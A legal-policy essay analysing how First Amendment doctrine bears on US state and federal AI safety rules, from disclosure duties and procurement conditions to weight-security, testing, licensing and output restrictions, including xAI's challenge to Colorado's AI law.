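The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI shows how much information a government can demand without requiring companies to publish it. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began investigating possible consumer protection violations that summer and confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

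The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new disclosure law. It can ask follow-up questions and compare a company's public claims with its internal records, which a reader of a safety report can't do.

But an investigation usually starts after something has gone wrong, and the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case or publishes its findings. It also depends on officials' priorities, which can change with an election. An investigation isn't necessarily easier on companies, either. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, and answering a subpoena this broad may well cost more than preparing SB 53's transparency report.

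### Making publication a condition of government contracts

A state can also seek disclosure as a customer. If it is buying a model for its hospitals, it can refuse any bid that doesn't include safety test results, as a private hospital could. The seller would be describing a product to a buyer, which comes close to even the narrowest definition of commercial speech.

The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits the government's power to make people give up free-speech rights in return for a benefit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court said the government may define what its money pays for but can't use the money to control what recipients say outside the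 funded program.

Under that rule, a state could probably require test results for the model it is buying, and could have the vendor agree to let the state publish them. Requiring the vendor to publish a safety framework for every model it makes would be riskier, because most of that document would be unrelated to the purchase. A requirement to declare that advanced AI threatens humanity would almost certainly fail. The Supreme Court has also held that governments generally can't end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public issues, so a state couldn't safely drop a developer for criticizing its AI laws.

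Contract conditions cover only companies that want the state's business. A developer with plenty of private customers can decline to bid, and so can the company with the most to hide. The state would learn about the models it buys, but perhaps nothing about a more capable model that a developer keeps for internal use.

### Relying on voluntary reports and deception law

Under the least intrusive design, companies decide whether to publish, and the state punishes them if they mislead customers. The state could also offer the kind of incentive the Ninth Circuit suggested in the climate case, for instance faster procurement reviews for developers that publish their test results.

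However, deception law gives companies a reason to be vague. It is hard to sue a company for writing "we take safety seriously," but if the company publishes 30 test results, the attorney general can check each one. Saying nothing is safer still, because deception law generally reaches an omission only when the missing fact makes the company's other statements misleading, as when a company advertises a model as thoroughly tested but hides that it failed the most important test.

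Officials also need a way to discover false claims. If a developer announces that its filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, a researcher without access to the test data may never find out that the real figure is 80%. A state that chose this design would still need to protect employees who report false claims and to give officials the power to demand the underlying records.

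## Whether rules on conduct would face less First Amendment risk

A law that makes an AI developer test a model, guard its weights or keep it off the market may be easier to defend under the First Amendment than a law that makes the developer publish a report about the model. Judges in free-speech cases compare burdens on speech, not financial costs, so this can be true even though withholding a finished model could cost a company billions of dollars and a report costs a tiny fraction of that. The Ninth Circuit made this kind of comparison in *Sanchez* when it named direct limits on emissions as an alternative to climate reports.

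A 2023 Texas statute imposed both kinds of duty on pornography websites, requiring them to check that visitors were adults and to display health warnings. Pornhub stopped serving Texas rather than check ages, so the age checks were probably the heavier burden on business. The Fifth Circuit nevertheless blocked only the warnings, and the Supreme Court upheld the age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

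A rule on conduct loses its First Amendment advantage if the conduct it regulates is itself speech. Some AI developers now argue that building a model is speech, and no appeals court has settled the question.

### How courts separate conduct from speech

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War, and he was convicted under a federal law against destroying the cards. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court assumed that he was expressing an idea but upheld his conviction. The Court set a test for laws that restrict conduct and burden expression only as a side effect. The government must have the power to pass the law and a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law may burden expression no more than that interest requires. The draft card law passed because the government used the cards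 to run the draft and the law applied to anyone who destroyed one, whatever their reason.

*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) applied similar reasoning to compelled speech. Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters less access than they gave other employers. The schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and complained that they would have to send emails and post notices for the recruiters. The Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that the law regulated access to students and that the emails were incidental to that regulation. By the same logic, a ban on race discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

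*FAIR* gives a state a way to defend some paperwork requirements. If a law makes a developer run a hacking test, requiring a form that records the date and score is arguably incidental to requiring the test. SB 53's transparency report is harder to defend this way because the act doesn't order any particular test.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) limits how far a state can take this argument. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling records of each doctor's prescriptions for use in marketing. The state described the records as a commodity, but the Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech and that Vermont had singled out marketers and their message. Training data, model weights and model outputs are also information, so a state can't escape the First Amendment merely by calling a model a product.

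### The Supreme Court's rulings of 2025 and 2026

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. About 170 million Americans used the app to speak and to watch others speak. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It then used intermediate scrutiny because one of Congress's reasons, keeping Americans' data away from the Chinese government, was unrelated to what people posted. It also deferred to the government's prediction about what China might do.

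A state defending a ban on releasing a dangerous model would rely heavily on *TikTok*. If Congress can close a forum as large as TikTok over data security, a state can presumably keep one model off the market because it breaks into computers. But the justices deferred to Congress on national security and a foreign adversary, and a state legislature would probably get less deference.

*Paxton* is less useful to a state defending an AI law than the result suggests. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny to age checks because Texas may keep sexually explicit material away from children, checking ages is an ordinary way to do that, and any burden on adults was incidental. That reasoning starts from speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect when the audience is a child. A state could use it to defend an AI law only where the state has a similar power to block the content, for instance when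 a model helps someone commit a particular crime.

The biggest obstacle for states is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Colorado replied that it was regulating a medical treatment, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed 8–1 on March 31, 2026, because the law determined which views Chiles could express, even though Colorado classified her speech as treatment.

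Gorsuch also restated that a burden on speech counts as incidental if the speech is closely bound up with separately unlawful conduct, such as offering contraband for sale, or if the law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the conduct's message. His example of the second kind was a ban on outdoor fires, which a city can enforce against someone burning a flag. It isn't enough that a law mostly covers conduct.

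NetChoice reads *Chiles* to mean that states can't bar AI systems from making certain recommendations by calling the ban a rule on business conduct. That reading is fair for a law that specifies what advice a chatbot may not give. It doesn't apply to a rule about who may enter the room where a company stores its model weights, because that rule applies regardless of the model's output.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added a qualification that could help states. Colorado had taken a side in a debate, but Kagan wrote that a law based on subject matter and neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question. She said the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when there is no realistic risk that officials are suppressing ideas. A ban on step-by-step instructions for making nerve gas would fit that description much better than Colorado's law did.

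### Computer code as speech

The question of whether software is speech dates to the 1990s, when the federal government treated strong encryption almost as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a license first. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that his source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The ruling is not precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then loosened the rules.

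The Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor's challenge to the same kind of export rules. It reasoned that programmers use code to exchange ideas about programming. But it recognized that code also performs functions, and it indicated that intermediate scrutiny was the right test.

The Second Circuit relied on that second feature in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court agreed that the program was speech but compared it to a skeleton key. It upheld an order to take the program down because the law targeted its ability to unlock DVDs, not the information it conveyed to readers.

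Model weights are probably more like Corley's program than Bernstein's. They consist of billions or trillions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, and people mostly obtain them to run the model. A researcher could answer that other researchers learn from open weights, as programmers learned from source code. Even if a court accepted that, under *Junger* and *Corley* it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about what the weights can do.

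### Whether a model's outputs are anyone's speech

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what a language model produces. They based this partly on the company's choices in training the model and partly on users' rights to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech.

Peter Salib disagreed in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). In his view, when a model produces a paragraph, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating, because the model has no rights and the developer didn't choose the words and often couldn't have predicted them. He was particularly concerned with safety laws, which he expected companies to challenge on free-speech grounds.

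Salib is persuasive about developers. A company that has no idea its model will explain how to culture a pathogen isn't expressing anything when the model does so. His argument about users is weaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign political propaganda, although the foreign authors had no First Amendment rights. If readers' rights could protect that mail, they could also protect a chatbot's answers, at least when those answers would be lawful to print in a book.

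The best-known ruling on chatbot outputs left open whether they are speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

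Developers also rely on *Moody*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior without applying the platform's own standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a person is still making an expressive choice after handing content decisions to an AI system. A language model's developer falls somewhere in between, because it trains the model toward certain answers but doesn't choose each one.

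### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

xAI has made the widest claim about what counts as expression. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which it filed nine days after *Chiles*, challenged Colorado's SB 24-205. That law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, and covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring and lending. It combined a conduct rule with disclosure duties. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," and they had to describe those risks, and what they were doing about them, to business customers, the public and the attorney general. The penalty was $20,000 per violation.

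According to xAI, "every choice" it makes in developing its model, Grok, is an expressive act. It gave the example of a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Denver's Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. Developers make similar judgments when they pick data, rank answers and write standing instructions. xAI said it would have to alter those judgments to reduce bias, for instance by adding "she worked as an engineer" wherever the training data contains "he worked as an engineer."

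xAI also claimed that the law would deprive users of Grok's unaltered answers, and that it discriminated by viewpoint because it exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A separate count attacked the disclosure duties as compelled speech.

The viewpoint argument was the strongest after *Chiles*, since Colorado had written its preference into the definition. The claim about "every choice" goes too far. Choosing to train a model to be blunt about politics may well be expressive under *Moody*, but choosing how many passwords protect the weights is not. The difference matters for safety. xAI describes filters that check whether an output contains instructions for a weapon of mass destruction, and lists such guardrails among the things developers have discretion over. If every guardrail were an editorial choice, a law requiring such filters would face strict scrutiny.

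The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, the first time it had intervened against a state's regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It based its equal protection claim on the law's duty to prevent unintentional disparities and its exemption for diversity efforts. The court let the department join the same day under a civil rights statute that gives the federal government a right to intervene in important equal protection cases. The statute's focus on equal protection may be one reason the department left the speech claims to xAI.

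Colorado did little to defend the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records that both sides asked the court to suspend the case, and that on April 27 a magistrate judge barred the attorney general from enforcing the law or any replacement passed in the same session. The bar lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future request for a preliminary injunction.

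On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and covers only automated tools used in consequential decisions. The remaining duties concern transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

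Colorado therefore removed its main conduct rule and kept duties to disclose. That may be the better political choice, but it isn't obviously safer under the First Amendment. EPIC thinks the repeal may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, but the case is still open. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes its regulations to seek an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The docket showed no injunction request in mid-November, and no judge has ruled on whether building a model is expression.

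### Rules on feeds and on payments

California's SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a platform can show a user under 18 a personalized feed, which chooses posts using information about the viewer. The trade group NetChoice argued that these feeds are the platforms' speech, but in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit refused to block that part of the law. The court reasoned that some feeds may express a platform's views and others may not, so NetChoice couldn't win for all its members at once. A company would have to bring evidence about its own feed.

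The court did block a provision that required platforms to hide the number of "likes" from minors by default, treating it as a limit on content because it restricted a particular piece of information. A developer challenging a conduct rule should expect the same treatment the platforms got on feeds. It would have to show which of its engineering choices carry a message, and a general statement about AI and expression probably wouldn't be enough.

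The Ninth Circuit's *Fresenius Medical Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) is the best counterexample to the idea that conduct rules are safer. Dialysis companies gave large sums to a charity that helps kidney patients pay for insurance, and they earned more when those patients had private coverage. California responded by capping what insurers paid donor companies for treating patients the charity helped. It also required the charity to tell patients about all their coverage options.

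Although the cap looks like ordinary price regulation, it failed because it applied only to companies that donated, and donating to a charity that lobbies and educates is protected association. The Ninth Circuit noted that California could have capped the rates for everyone. The required notice passed the Zauderer test, but California still lost on the notice because the law had no severability clause and the court held that the notice couldn't stand without the rest.

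A legislature can safely use computing power or revenue to trigger an AI testing requirement. If it made testing stricter for companies that publish essays about AI risk, or that fund groups opposed to regulation, the rule would probably fail a First Amendment challenge even though testing is conduct.

### Grading six kinds of rule

No court has ruled on any of these rules for advanced AI, so the grades are predictions. They use the same scale as the grades for SB 53's duties.

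| Rule | Likely test | Grade | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Ordinary review, or *O'Brien* | Strong | Applying it to developers that want to publish their weights |
| Run specified safety tests | Ordinary review, or *O'Brien* | Strong | Testing for political opinions |
| Hire an outside auditor | Ordinary review for the audit | Strong | Making the developer publish the findings |
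| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | *O'Brien* | Arguable, leaning toward the state | Open weights, or a risk that depends on ideas |
| Get a license before release | *O'Brien*, or the rules on prior restraint | Arguable | Vague criteria and no deadline |
| Block certain outputs | Strict scrutiny, unless the output is unprotected | Arguable for weapons instructions, weak for opinions | Favoring one side of a debate |

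A rule requiring developers to secure their model weights is the easiest to defend because preventing theft has nothing to do with a message. The state's interest is also strong, since nobody can recall weights once thieves have copied them. The rule is harder to defend when it applies to a developer that deliberately gives its weights away. Because a duty to keep the weights secret would bar that developer from publishing them, the state would have to defend the rule as a ban on publishing.

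Mandatory testing also regulates what engineers do. A law could require a developer to try 500 times to get a model to break into practice networks, and the developer would express nothing by complying. The state has to keep that duty separate from any duty to write an assessment, such as the one in California's children's code at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. If a law requires a model to pass the test before release, a judge will look at what counts as failing. Failing a model for breaking into a network regulates what it does, but failing it for giving the wrong answer about immigration would limit opinion.

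Illinois's SB 315 requires both an audit and publication of the findings. A state can require companies to open their records to an independent auditor, as securities law has long done for financial accounts. A legislature that dropped the publication duty would avoid most of the free-speech risk, but the public would then learn about bad findings only if the state acted on them.

### Bans on release and the vetoed SB 1047

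The best-known rule of this kind is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It would have applied to models above SB 53's computing threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to secure those models, keep the ability to shut them down, hire auditors, and refrain from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September on policy grounds, objecting mainly that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings.

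A developer would correctly argue that a ban on release blocks all of a model's output, which burdens users far more than a report burdens the company. This is why the grade is not "strong." But the Supreme Court has allowed the government to close a place of speech for reasons unrelated to speech. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court let New York close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. The Court didn't apply First Amendment scrutiny, since prostitution isn't expression and the closure law covered any building used for it.

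Autonomous hacking fits *Arcara* well, because a model that breaks into a hospital's network is engaging in conduct, even if it produces text along the way. Biological weapons are a harder case, because the danger lies in the information the model gives people. A state regulating that danger comes closer to restricting information because of its content, and a challenger would cite *Sorrell* and *Chiles*.

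The state would also have to show that a ban burdens speech no more than necessary. A developer that offers its model through its own servers could propose filters and monitoring as an alternative, and a judge might agree. SB 1047's wording would have helped the state, because a model with good enough safeguards wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk, so the ban wouldn't have covered it. A developer that publishes weights can't propose safeguards as easily, since users can remove them.

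### Why a license is riskier than a penalty

A prior restraint is a rule or court order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other restriction on speech, partly because the public never sees what officials suppressed. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security.

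The case closest to AI risk was never finally decided. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge thought that mistakenly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war, and that this risk outweighed the usual rule against blocking publication in advance. The government abandoned the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The ruling is some authority for blocking a dangerous technical publication, but it comes from a single trial judge.

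SB 1047 would have let the developer decide whether to release a model, with no license needed, and face the consequences if it was wrong. A licensing law would keep the model off the market until an official approved it.

Whether courts called that a prior restraint would depend on how they saw the release of a model. A drug company can't sell a new drug without federal approval, and few people would call that censorship. The Supreme Court has said that ordinary permits, such as building permits, don't raise the same concern as permits aimed at newspapers or films. But if a court saw releasing a model as publishing, the state would need the safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials would have to decide quickly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and get a prompt ruling from a court.

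A licensing law should therefore list measurable criteria, such as a completed set of tests and a security inspection, and treat an application as approved if the agency misses its deadline. A standard like "in the public interest" would let an official delay a model's release because of the political views in its output. A permit to start a large training run would carry less First Amendment risk than a permit to release the resulting model, because there is nothing to publish before training begins.

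### Limits on what a model may produce

Rules on outputs come closest to censorship, even though they look like product safety rules. A state might forbid a model to give expert help with a nerve agent, but it would have to judge compliance by reading the model's words, and *Chiles* makes it very hard to classify such a rule as a regulation of conduct.

The state could still win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), one of the cases Gorsuch relied on, the Supreme Court treated a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice as a regulation of speech and still upheld it. The justices stressed that people could still say what they liked independently of those groups. A narrow ban on detailed weapons instructions has a similar justification and would let people discuss chemical weapons in general.

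Existing criminal law usually bans dangerous instruction much more narrowly than an AI law would have to. For example, a federal statute forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends a violent federal crime or knows that the learner does. A developer whose model answers millions of anonymous questions has neither that intent nor that knowledge, so the statute would not apply.

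A state could instead make developers pay for harm their models cause. In *Chiles*, the Court distinguished Colorado's ban from malpractice suits, in which a patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Those requirements leave more room for protected speech, but they also mean a developer would be liable only after someone had been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the harm is an epidemic.

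xAI is already challenging an output rule on a different subject, Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the Justice Department had filed in support of the company and that a federal judge was weighing an injunction on August 20. A ruling would offer only limited guidance on output rules about weapons, because the fake images invade a particular person's privacy, and recognizing that harm doesn't require predicting a catastrophe.

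### What conduct rules cost in other ways

Even if a state conduct rule survives a First Amendment challenge, Congress can override it. A rule on testing or release is more likely than a reporting duty to conflict with a national standard, because a company can file two reports more easily than it can build two models. xAI acknowledged in April 2026 that Congress hadn't enacted any of the proposed national frameworks, but the administration has continued to press states over their AI laws. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

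Conduct rules also face challenges under the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between the states. A state may not discriminate against outside businesses or place burdens on interstate trade that clearly outweigh the local benefits. xAI also sued Colorado on this ground. It has no office there, and the law applied wherever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so one state's rule about training can determine what model people in every other state get.

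The Supreme Court made it harder to challenge state laws for their effects on business in other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. The Court refused to strike down the law merely because it changed how farmers elsewhere worked. Under that ruling, a state has a good argument for regulating the models companies offer within its borders, but would have a much weaker one for trying to control training in another state when nobody offers the model to its residents.

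The most practical drawback of conduct rules is that the state has to know what to require. A legislature that orders a specific test has to choose it without information from required disclosures, and a good test for this year's models may be useless for next year's. If the law leaves the choice to an agency, the agency needs people who understand the models about as well as the developers do.

An agency also has to find out whether companies obey, and inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they had to comply. An AI law can provide for such a review, though this would cause some delay.

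A state that chose conduct rules would still need developers to hand over records, and probably to write something for the regulator. This would compel a little speech, but in its most defensible form. Like the recruiters' emails in *FAIR*, the writing would accompany an act that the state may require, and a developer would struggle to argue that a test log expresses a view about whether AI is dangerous.
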